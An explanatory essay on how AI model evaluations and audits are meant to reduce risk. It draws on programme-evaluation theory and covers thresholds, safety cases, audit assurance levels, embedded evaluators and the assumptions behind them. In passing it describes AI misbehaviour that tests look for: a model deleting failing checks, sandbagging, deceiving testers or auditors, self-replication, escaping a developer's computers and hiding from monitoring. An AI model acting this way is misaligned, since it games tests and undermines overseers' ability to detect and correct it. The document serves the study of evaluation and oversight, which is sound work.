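# How AI Model Evaluations Are Supposed to Reduce Risk, and What They Assume About Regulation

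## Theories of change, evaluations and audits

AI model evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The companies that train the most advanced systems, known as developers, test their own models, and outside organisations test them too. Much of the interest is in dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving the people who supervise the system. Testing reduces these dangers only if somebody acts differently because of the results. Some of the organisations that do the testing have therefore published a theory of change, which sets out the causal steps by which they expect testing to reduce risk and the assumptions that each step needs.

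### Where the idea comes from

The term "theory of change" comes from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether social programmes work. Edward Suchman, an American sociologist, wrote in 1967 that a programme can fail in two ways. Its staff may not carry out the planned activities (implementation failure), or they may carry them out without producing the expected effect (theory failure). Carol Weiss, an evaluation researcher at Harvard, popularised the phrase "theories of change" in her 1995 essay *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*. She traced the history back to Suchman in a 1997 chapter, which was reprinted with a commentary by Rogers (2007) in *Theory-Based Evaluation*.

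Weiss wrote about large anti-poverty initiatives that worked on schools, health care, housing and jobs in a neighbourhood at once. Researchers could not randomly assign neighbourhoods to such a programme, so they could not prove its effect in the usual way. She proposed that evaluators write down how the people running a programme believe it works, in steps as small as possible, and then collect evidence on each step.

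Weiss's simple example was job training for poor teenagers. The theory is that teenagers who learn a trade and some work habits will find work. Weiss broke it into fifteen steps. Teenagers have to hear about the course, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to turn up and teach well. Jobs have to exist in the trades the course covers, employers have to hire the graduates, and the graduates have to stay. The trainers control only a few of these steps. Weiss wrote that, in the best cases, such programmes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. An evaluator who measured only employment could not tell whether bad teaching or a shortage of jobs had kept the increase small.

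Weiss also made the broader claim that "all policy is theory", meaning that anyone who adopts a policy is betting that doing A will bring about B.

Officials now use a standard layout for theories of change. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK Government's central guidance on evaluating public policy, starts with inputs and moves to outputs, outcomes and impact, with assumptions written in between. It counts activities as inputs, though many other versions list them separately. For an AI evaluation, the inputs are money, staff and access to the model, and the activity is the testing. The output is a finding, the outcome is a decision that a developer or regulator makes differently, and the impact is less harm.

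Rogers complained that many organisations just join five boxes with unlabelled arrows, which leaves out the assumptions behind each step. She preferred an example about security cameras in car parks. Cameras might reduce theft because guards catch thieves, or because thieves see the cameras and stay away. The first explanation assumes that somebody is watching the screens, while the second assumes only that thieves believe somebody is. An unlabelled arrow doesn't show which explanation is meant. The UK Government suggests a useful remedy called the negative programme theory, which lists all the reasons why the steps might not happen in practice.

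Writing down a theory of change does not guarantee that anyone will test it. In *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, Birckmayer and Weiss (2000) examined six published evaluations of this type and found that the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the programme's theory.

### The basic terms

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. They might give it a copy of a badly configured web server and count how often it gains control of the server. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do without being told to. Testers might ask it to repair a program, let it delete the checks that the program fails, and count how often it does so. A model may be very capable of deceiving people but seldom do it, so one kind of score is a poor substitute for the other.

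How dangerous a model is also depends on its situation. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, calls the resources and opportunities a system has in a given situation its "affordances". The same model is less dangerous in a chat window than with an internet connection and a company's passwords. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an evaluation can go out of date when users give an unchanged model new tools or responsibilities.

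An audit examines a model, a developer or its practices against stated claims or standards. If a developer claims to test every model for hacking ability before release, an auditor can ask for the test records and compare their dates with the release dates. Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that people in the field often use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) treats model evaluation as one of five categories of audit, alongside audits of training plans, deployment, security and governance. But the distinction is worth keeping, because an auditor who asks only whether the tests took place could pass a developer whose model broke into every server in those tests.

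*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, makes a related distinction between checking a developer's claims and testing a system against criteria independent of those claims. Checking claims lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and US consumer-protection law already has remedies for false claims, but there is little to check when a developer claims very little.

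An independent evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its practices, such as a non-profit given three weeks of access to an unreleased model. The term excludes the developer's own safety team. Independence comes in degrees, and Bogen looks at who controls which systems the evaluator examines, which questions it may ask, and how much of its findings others can read.

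A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has promised, or a law requires, particular measures. For example, a threshold might be taking over a simulated company network without human help in at least 5 of 20 attempts. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the worrying result before they run the test. Anyone who sets the threshold afterwards can set it just above the model's score. Setting it well also requires first considering which harms matter, how bad they would be and how likely they are. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this work risk assessment and treats it as separate from evaluation, which checks a system against the expectations set by the risk assessment.

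An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific action if a model reaches a set threshold. A developer might announce that if a model takes over the network in 5 of 20 attempts, the company will not release it until a filter reliably blocks requests for help with intrusions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. For a customer-service assistant, the developer might argue that the model failed every intrusion task and that the assistant cannot run code anyway.

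If-then commitments and safety cases place the burden of proof differently. Under an if-then commitment, the developer goes ahead unless a test finds a problem, so a weak test works in the developer's favour. With a safety case, the developer must first persuade somebody that the evidence is good enough, so a weak test leaves the argument incomplete.

### One result, followed to the end

The route from an evaluation to a lower risk has five links, each of them a causal step that can fail:

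1. An evaluator runs a test.
2. Someone interprets the result.
3. The evaluator reports the finding without distortion.
4. Someone with authority acts on it.
5. The action lowers the risk.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in six weeks, has adopted the network threshold above (5 successes in 20 attempts), and hires an independent evaluator. With a basic set-up, the model takes over the simulated network in 2 of 20 attempts. The evaluator then spends a week on elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full ability, by giving it better tools, clearer instructions and a place to keep notes. In 20 new attempts, the model succeeds 7 times. If the evaluator had stopped after the first day, it would have reported that the model was below the threshold.

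The score of 7 is above 5, but the evaluator still has to interpret it. With only 20 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15 to 59 per cent. Unlike many real networks, the simulated one had no security staff watching for intruders. On the other hand, criminals would have months to improve their set-up, while the evaluator had a week. The evaluator concludes that the model could probably help a moderately skilled criminal break into a poorly defended company.

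The evaluator then writes a report, which the contract lets the developer redact before publication. If the developer removes the scores and leaves a sentence about "some ability on cyber tasks", what remains is true, but outside readers cannot tell that the model crossed the threshold.

The company's head of security reads the full version and agrees with it, but she has no power to delay a release. The chief executive, who does, postpones the launch by a month, has engineers build the filter, and restricts the unfiltered version to security firms the company has vetted.

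Whether the risk falls now depends on people outside the company. The filter has to stop determined criminals as well as curious students, and criminals will switch to a rival's model if it is equally capable and free to download. Even if the risk does fall, the evaluator may not have caused it. The UK Government tells its own evaluators to ask what would have happened anyway. If the developer's staff had already found the same ability and planned the same filter, the evaluator's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the evaluation, is close to zero.

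### What has to be true

The assumptions behind this story are of three kinds, and they differ in who could put them right.

Some assumptions are about measurement, such as that the evaluator brought out most of what the model can do, that the simulated network resembles real ones, and that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Researchers can check these assumptions with more experiments, and if one is false, they can fix the problem with a better test.

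Other assumptions are about institutions. A law or contract has to give the evaluator access to the model and the freedom to report, and some rule or incentive has to make the developer respond. If these conditions are not met, better testing cannot fix the problem. Even a perfect measurement of the model's hacking ability would not have given the head of security the power to delay the launch. Checking these assumptions means reading statutes, contracts and the record of what developers did after earlier findings.

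The remaining assumptions are about the world, above all that few companies can build such models and that abilities grow gradually. If fifty companies can train an equally capable model, delaying one of them achieves little. If abilities jump from one model to the next, a developer can go from well below a threshold to far above it with no warning and no filter ready. Neither evaluators nor any single developer can do much about these conditions. Apollo Research's list of assumptions contains all three kinds.

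A wrong assumption about the world can also undermine a measurement. For example, thresholds that leave a margin for error are only as reliable as the guess about how fast abilities grow. It is still useful to ask whether a failure came from the measurement or from an assumption about the world, because organisations that test AI systems tend to respond to every failure with a better test.

### Why a true finding can change nothing

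Even if the measurement is right and the report is honest, a responsible company that learns of a danger may not deal with it. Health educators used to make a similar mistake in believing that better knowledge changes people's attitudes and so their behaviour. Rogers listed this discredited theory among the poor ones still in use in 2007. Weiss's 1997 chapter gives an example, a programme that tried to prevent teenage drug use by involving parents. Many parents were hard to reach, and those who attended did not believe that their own children's friends used drugs, so they did not keep an eye on the friendships.

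According to Weiss, the mechanism of change is the response that an activity produces in people, never the activity itself. Contraceptive counselling, for example, may reduce pregnancies because women learn something or gain the confidence to insist on contraception. If neither happens, even excellent counselling has no effect. In the invented case, the risk fell because the chief executive decided to wait. A theory of change for AI evaluation therefore has to explain why he would wait when a launch date had been announced and a rival was about to release its own model. He might fear a regulator or a lawsuit. Bogen found that nearly all the stated goals of AI assessment rest on an unspoken assumption that the work will "somehow motivate institutions" to reduce the risks it detects, and that people differ dramatically over what the incentive is.

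Small changes to the story can make the finding useless. The report might arrive the day after the launch, when withdrawing the model would anger customers. Or it might arrive in time, but if nobody set a threshold beforehand, 7 out of 20 becomes one of many considerations in a meeting about the release schedule. Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that auditors could only make recommendations, and that developers decided whether to follow them. In Suchman's terms this is theory failure, because the evaluators did everything they had planned but it did not have the effect they expected.

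People who evaluate government programmes have had the same trouble for decades, and some now plan for it. The British government's Evaluation Task Force, a unit with 15 staff and a budget of about £950,000 for 2021–22, exists to get evidence into spending decisions. The first activity in its *Theory of Change* (2022) is building relationships with policy and finance officials across government, the people who would have to use the results.

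A finding that doesn't change one decision may still do some good by another route. Weiss noted that a counselling programme might help a young woman through emotional support, practical advice or a referral elsewhere, and she advised evaluators to follow every plausible route until the evidence showed that its effects had ended. The developer's engineers might learn from the 7 successes in 20 what to fix in the next model, or a legislator might conclude from them that testing should be compulsory. But each route has its own steps and depends on different people responding, so an evaluator who relies on one needs evidence for it too.

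## How organisations say evaluation reduces risk

Organisations that test AI systems mostly agree on how a test should lead to less risk, except on who should act on a bad result and what would make them act. In 2023 the main writers on the subject relied on the developer to act, and wanted laws to compel it in the long run. Later writers added customers, insurers and the general public.

### Evaluation as advice to the developer

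*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) shows its theory of change in a single diagram. Tests for dangerous capabilities and for harmful propensities (the latter called "alignment evaluations") inform risk assessments, which feed into decisions about governing the model. The paper covers extreme harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Several of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among the leading developers that such testing would restrain.

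In the rest of the paper they explained who acts at each step:

1. The developer's own staff test the model. So do independent auditors, and outside researchers to whom the developer gives access.
2. The developer turns the results into a risk assessment, once before a large training run and again before release.
3. The developer decides whether to train and release the model, and how closely to guard it.
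4. The developer reports the results to people outside the company, such as regulators, scientists and other developers.
5. Those people respond. Another developer might avoid a training method that went wrong, or a regulator might ban it.

A developer that gets a worrying result during training can pause the run, look for the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Before release, it can cancel the launch or restrict who uses the model. Shevlane and colleagues also advise developers to make pauses easier by avoiding firm promises to customers or investors about release dates, and by having other useful work ready for the computers that a pause would leave idle.

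The weak point is the phrase "inform (or bind)", which Shevlane and colleagues used to describe how risk assessments affect the important decisions. If an assessment only informs a decision, the developer can read it and go ahead anyway. A binding assessment needs someone to enforce it. They suggested that in a mature system a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator, and they asked policymakers to make external audits compulsory for highly capable models. So the process in their diagram works for a willing developer, but constraining an unwilling one would require the laws they recommended.

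Reporting to outsiders can also backfire. Dangerous abilities often rise with general ability, so a rival that sees the scores may learn that it is falling behind and cut its safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested that developers warn each other promptly about alignment problems but share less about dangerous capabilities. Developers would report only that a model has crossed some high threshold, and withhold the details until release. The drawback is that other developers learn late what the model can do.

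### Apollo Research's five kinds of audit

Apollo Research's November 2023 account traces the causes of an AI system's effects on the world, starting before the model is trained. Computing power and data go into training, training gives the model its abilities, and the affordances people then give the model determine which of those abilities it can use. Auditors can step in wherever someone makes a decision along this chain, and the account's five kinds of audit deal with different decisions.

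Auditors first review the training plans, examining the data, computing power and design of the training run, to prevent a dangerous system from being created. Model evaluation then examines the trained model by testing its behaviour and, as far as the methods allow, by studying its inner workings, which is known as interpretability.

A deployment audit covers who gets what kind of access. Letting the public question a model is very different from releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. A security audit covers unintended access, such as a thief copying the weights or the model escaping from the company's computers. Governance audits cover the institutions, including regulators and the auditors themselves. In the invented case of the hacking model, a governance auditor could have pointed out that the head of security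 had no power to delay a launch.

Model evaluations reduce risk directly when they lead a developer to hold back a dangerous system, and Apollo Research pointed out that tests need not find every flaw to be worth doing. It also expected evaluations to affect politics and investment indirectly. A demonstration that a model can hack better than any human might persuade legislators to require safety measures. Investors and the public might trust AI more if it avoids accidents like those that damaged confidence in nuclear power.

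The most ambitious indirect effect is on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Without good tests, a developer may release a misaligned system without noticing, which could cause a catastrophic accident, so it would have to get alignment right the first time. Good tests would let the developer detect the misalignment in the laboratory, change the training and try again. Apollo Research described this as turning alignment from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one, like most problems in engineering. Researchers would also learn from the repeated attempts which techniques work.

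How much a test reduces risk depends on how many misaligned systems it catches. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30 of every 100 training attempts produce a misaligned system, and the test catches 24 of those without failing any sound ones. A developer that tries again after every failure will release a misaligned system about 8 per cent of the time (6 of the 76 that pass), down from 30 per cent with no test. If the test catches only 6 of the 30, the figure is about 26 per cent, and the developer probably feels much safer than it is.

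Repeated attempts can also make the test less reliable. Apollo Research acknowledged that the systems that pass every test may be the ones best at deceiving testers, because the process keeps whatever passes. If a new training technique cut failures from 24 in 100 to 5, the scores would look the same whether it had made the models safer or taught them to pass. The argument also depends on the developer being willing to hold back every failed system, however many attempts it takes.

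Apollo Research intended to work as an outside auditor, and it claimed that outsiders have nine advantages over a developer's own testers. The most basic is that outsiders have less reason to want a good result. A developer's testers may go easy on a model because they don't want their colleagues to think they are slowing everyone down. A second check also catches some of what the first one misses. If two teams each overlook 20 per cent of dangerous systems, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent will get past both. If the teams use the same tests, more than that will get past, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

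An outside auditor that works with several companies can also reuse its tools and expertise, compare safety cultures, warn about a careless company, and publish summaries that reassure each developer that its rivals are not racing ahead recklessly. It can be more open about its methods than a developer would be, spend its profits on better tests, help regulators write standards, and lobby for good regulation. Apollo Research admitted that an auditing organisation has an incentive to ask for more regulation rather than good regulation, and that developers could use audits to cover for poor safety practices or as an excuse to do less safety work of their own.

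### Eight assumptions, two of them about law

Apollo Research listed eight assumptions behind its account. It said that if they were wrong, auditing might be a poor use of people's time, or auditors would have to change their strategy considerably.

1. Law demands external, independent audits.
2. Law demands action after a concerning evaluation.
3. Researchers can solve alignment by working on current systems, and abilities do not jump so suddenly that a new system fools every audit at once.
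4. Audits are affordable, and fast enough to keep up with systems that may go on learning after release.
5. Developers can contain a system during training, before any auditor has examined it.
6. Only a handful of organisations can build the most powerful systems.
7. Interpretability improves enough to support much stronger claims about safety than tests of behaviour can.
8. Developers do not train their systems, even indirectly, to pass the audits.

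The reason for the assumption about compulsory audits is commercial. In 2023 Apollo Research saw general goodwill towards safety audits inside the leading developers. But more capable systems are both more profitable to release and more dangerous, so developers lose more from a delay when auditors have more reason to ask for one. If developers choose their own auditors, the auditors compete on price, which makes audits worse and reduces safety. Apollo Research's main remedy was to take the choice of auditor away from developers. It thought common auditing standards and enforced regulations might also help.

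Apollo Research wanted the law to require action on audit results because, if an auditor's recommendations don't lead to anything that improves safety, "there is not much point in doing audits". A cooperative developer may act on a warning voluntarily, but an uncooperative one will go ahead anyway. Apollo Research therefore wanted particular results to trigger particular measures, enforced by a regulator.

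A country could easily satisfy one of these assumptions and not the other. If its law requires audits but no response to bad results, the auditor can get access and write a report, and the developer can still release the model. If its law requires a response to bad results but no independent audit, the developer runs the test that would trigger its own obligations, which gives it a reason to test less rigorously.

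Some of the other assumptions also involve regulation. Apollo Research expected most developers to avoid slow and expensive audits unless regulation forced them, and thought a world where everyone could train a powerful model would need very strong regulation.

### Audits that customers and insurers can use

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, described a route that relies less on compulsion. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors come from about two dozen other organisations. They wanted independent auditors with deep access to confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with recognised standards.

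They make the familiar argument that an auditor finds a problem and the developer fixes it. They also argue that audits influence the people who buy, insure and invest in AI. An auditor examines a company and publishes a conclusion. Customers and insurers, who could not have checked for themselves, then prefer the audited company or offer it better terms. Other developers see this and improve their practices so that they can pass too. Without audits, customers can't tell a careful developer that pays for safety work from a careless one that makes the same claims and spends less.

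For Shevlane and colleagues, bad results matter most, because they should stop or change a dangerous project. Good results matter more in Brundage and colleagues' account, where they also bring in customers and investors, so more people use the model. That is a benefit if the audit is right, but if it is wrong, the audit has helped to spread a dangerous product.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain.

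| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
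| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access to systems, interviews with staff | Selective reporting of good results; practice that departs from policy | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
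| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that only level 1 was achievable immediately, and that levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment in the methods. At level 1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so the audit may catch a developer's mistakes but is unlikely to catch deliberate deception.

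They also wanted auditors to look at whole companies, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead. A developer may offer a well-behaved public chatbot while using a riskier model with broader permissions internally. Or it may protect the chatbot well but secure the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the filters. In both cases, a favourable audit of the chatbot would be correct but would provide little information about the danger.

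Private auditors would do most of this work. Brundage and colleagues argued that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the technology, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit or supervise the auditors, and penalise negligent ones. Brundage and colleagues had financial auditing in mind, where private firms check the accounts and public authorities write the rules.

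Whether this can work without compulsory audits depends largely on whether buyers can tell a good audit from a bad one. Apollo Research's race-to-the-bottom argument assumes that a cheap audit is worth about as much to the developer as a strict one. Published assurance levels address this directly, since an insurer could refuse to cover a company that had passed only at level 1. But investors in ordinary companies also rely on professional audits, and those have failed badly. Brundage and colleagues cited Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a few leading AI developers, so their auditors could easily end up in the same position. At level 3, the proposal would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

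The voluntary version has another weakness, which the authors acknowledged. If only some developers take part, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. To widen participation, they recommended that governments require audits when buying AI systems and clarify which AI risks insurers may exclude from coverage. A developer that sells mainly to consumers might feel little pressure from government purchasing rules.

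### Government institutes, METR and the industry's own body

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test models before release and tell developers what they find. The developers then fix any problems. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the two bodies have already found safety problems that developers dealt with before release.

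In their first joint test, in 2024, the institutes evaluated an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 36 per cent of the apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. When testers tried to get around its safeguards, it gave answers that the safeguards should have prevented. The American institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for this work. A developer can often strengthen a weak safeguard without delaying the launch, so a test that finds one tells us little about what the developer would do if an institute found a problem that took months to fix.

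METR, a non-profit whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, grew out of ARC Evals, a team that tested whether GPT-4 and an early version of Claude could spread copies of themselves before the models' wider release. METR now also reviews the arguments that developers make about their own systems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The reviewers drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to tell readers wherever a conclusion relied on non-public evidence.

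This route works through publicity. When a developer claims that its system is acceptably safe, METR tells the public whether the evidence supports the claim, and a negative finding could damage the developer's reputation. Readers have to trust METR's account of the confidential evidence, and some of them need enough influence over the developer for its reputation to matter. METR also does work that mainly helps the developer. In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

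The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by leading developers, had issued some initial best practices by the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues listed them among the positive developments in outside assessment. An association like this can spread a good method among its members, but each member still decides whether to use it and what to do about the results.

### Anthropic's case for embedded evaluators

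On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company, with roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a report on the French technology site Clubic, gives the company's reasons. Anthropic knows more about its models than its evaluators do, and it wants to narrow the gap. It can't publish everything, because doing so would help criminals and reveal trade secrets. An embedded evaluator can read the confidential material and tell the public what it implies about the risk.

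Anthropic derived four requirements from this. Evaluators need enough expertise to understand how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to be aligned. They should hold no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it for money. They need access that covers training and safeguards, and they must be free to publish, although Anthropic can insist on narrowly defined redactions.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking early. The company conceded that the comparison is imperfect. The important difference for a theory of change is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can publish a warning but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

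Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also asked for that missing power. In a June 2026 essay, as The Decoder reported, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks, citing the US aviation regulator, the FAA, as an example. Anthropic had asked for less around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when it urged governments to enforce transparency about developers' safety plans and to make it easier for third parties, among others, to measure the risks. Amodei's 2026 proposal covers both of Apollo Research's assumptions about law. Developers can offer embedded evaluators before any such law exists.

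It is unclear whether embedded evaluators are meant to slow AI development. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that AI companies are promoting outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it. According to Clubic, however, Amodei presented embedded evaluators on 12 September as the first step of a plan for the whole industry to slow down. If the evaluators are a substitute for slowing down, Anthropic can respond to a bad finding with repairs while other work continues, but if they are a step towards an industry-wide slowdown, their findings have to reach somebody who can influence several developers at once.

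Embedded evaluators may also lose their view across the industry. Developers worry that embedded staff will take secrets to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, reported that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Several of Apollo Research's nine advantages depend on seeing more than one company.

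### Who has to respond

The agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people wrote them. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung co-wrote both *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and *Frontier AI Auditing*. Staff of Apollo Research and METR also contributed to the second paper, though its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Many of the writers also work for organisations that evaluate or develop the models, so they have some interest in concluding that evaluation works.

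The accounts differ most clearly in who has to respond to an evaluation result and what would make them respond. Where an account describes both a present and a future arrangement, the table lists both.

| Account | Intended audience of the result | Who must respond | What the account needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | The developer's decision-makers; also regulators, scientists and other developers | The developer | Voluntary cooperation at first, law later |
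| Apollo Research | Developers, regulators and the public | The developer, with a regulator able to compel it | Law |
| Brundage and colleagues | Company boards, customers, insurers, investors and governments | The developer, under pressure from customers and insurers | Publicity and commercial incentives, with public oversight of auditors |
| UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart | The developer and the government | The developer | Voluntary cooperation |
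| METR's reviews of risk reports | The public and the developer | The developer | Voluntary access, then publicity |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Each member company | Voluntary cooperation |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The public and Anthropic's management | Anthropic now; a government agency as well under Amodei's proposal | Voluntary cooperation and publicity now, law later |

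## From a test result to a judgement about danger

Before a developer, a customer or a regulator can respond to a test, someone has to decide what the score implies about danger. If a model fails all 20 hacking tasks, concluding that it would be little help to a criminal requires further assumptions about what criminals want, how well the tasks represent real crimes and how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

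*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions that a developer needs to get from a test result to a judgement about danger. Three concern existing models, and seven concern predictions about later ones. Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that nobody could yet justify many of the ten.

### What a low score takes for granted

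To test an existing model, developers usually list the ways it could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the harmful ones), and try to get the model to do them. They hold the model back if it succeeds and treat it as probably safe to release if it fails.

That conclusion assumes that the list of threats is complete. An evaluator might test whether a model can break into servers and never check whether it can phone an employee and talk him into giving up his password. Experts on crime can help fill such gaps, because the list only needs to cover what criminals would think of. It is much harder to list what an AI system might do on its own initiative. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, gave the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and might notice a biological threat that humans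 miss.

The developer also assumes that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning that any model capable of the harmful task could also do the proxy. Suppose the evaluator asks a model to write an attack program from scratch, and it fails. The model could still be very useful to a criminal who can buy such programs and only needs to work out which of ten thousand companies have left a known flaw unrepaired.

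Proxies can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: software scores every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

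*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that in October 2026 the company's coding agents succeeded on 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from data of this kind that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. But the gap is large enough that a one-week horizon shouldn't be taken to mean that a model can do a week of ordinary work.

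OpenAI's average also combines very different success rates. Its agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing code to run finished models. A criminal can choose the tasks a model is good at, so a model with a mediocre average on a set of hacking tasks may still be dangerous.

The remaining assumption about existing models is that testers elicit their abilities adequately, and it has been badly wrong at least once. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory a program has set aside. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then tested the same model without retraining it, but with better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work. It exploited 71 per cent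 of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, testers need to get more out of the model than attackers could. Testers may have an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to retrain it for the dangerous task. That advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the weights. Amateurs are easier to outdo than a foreign intelligence service, whose abilities are mostly secret.

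To rule out harm by a model acting on its own, testers have to come close to the limit of what it can do, because it might use abilities they never found. Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify a claim that testers had reached that limit. The model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Predicting the next model

Testing a finished model can come too late, because a thief could steal it before release or it could escape from the developer's computers. Developers therefore look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they see them. This plan requires seven more assumptions. The examples of failure in the table are invented.

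| What must be true | How it could fail | Could a developer justify it? Barnett and Thiergart's view |
|---|---|---|
| The list of threats covers what later models could do | The developer plans for a chatbot, and the next model can also send email and spend money | Perhaps one day for misuse; not for systems acting on their own |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursors | Testers use a puzzle game to measure planning, and the model loses because it misreads the board | As difficult as for existing models |
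| The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursors | The developer waits for a model that can remember a long plan, but a model that keeps written notes doesn't need to | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers bring out the precursors fully | Testers stop after trying a basic set-up | As difficult as for existing models |
| A large enough gap separates the precursors from the danger | Both appear between one test and the next | No |
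| The developer tracks everything that raises ability | It counts computing power, while better training data causes the improvement | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts are accurate | A new training method breaks the trend | Not yet, because forecasters have no track record |

The gap between the appearance of the precursor and that of the dangerous ability is the hardest of these to do without. Suppose a developer tests its model each time the computing power used in training doubles. At the first test, the model has neither ability. The precursor appears at 1.3 times the computing power of that test, and the dangerous ability at 1.8 times. The next test, at 2 times, finds both, so the developer gets no warning. Testing after every 20 per cent increase would have found the precursor at 1.44 times, in time to stop before the dangerous ability appeared.

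More frequent tests don't help if one improvement produces both abilities at once. Better scaffolding can also do this without extra training, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer that had scheduled its tests by computing power would have had no reason to run another.

Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Development would have to stop if a test revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. The second condition is a much bigger demand than the paper's title suggests. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge it very likely that the assumptions hold. According to the paper, nobody can show that for several of the assumptions, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would halt the development of such systems at once. A regulator unwilling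 to go that far could still require developers to disclose their assumptions.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more graduated rule, under which institutions may rely on a measurement only to the extent that evidence supports it. How much evidence they need depends on how severe an error would be, whether they could reverse it and what the alternatives are. This lets a regulator accept a rough test for a decision that is easy to undo.

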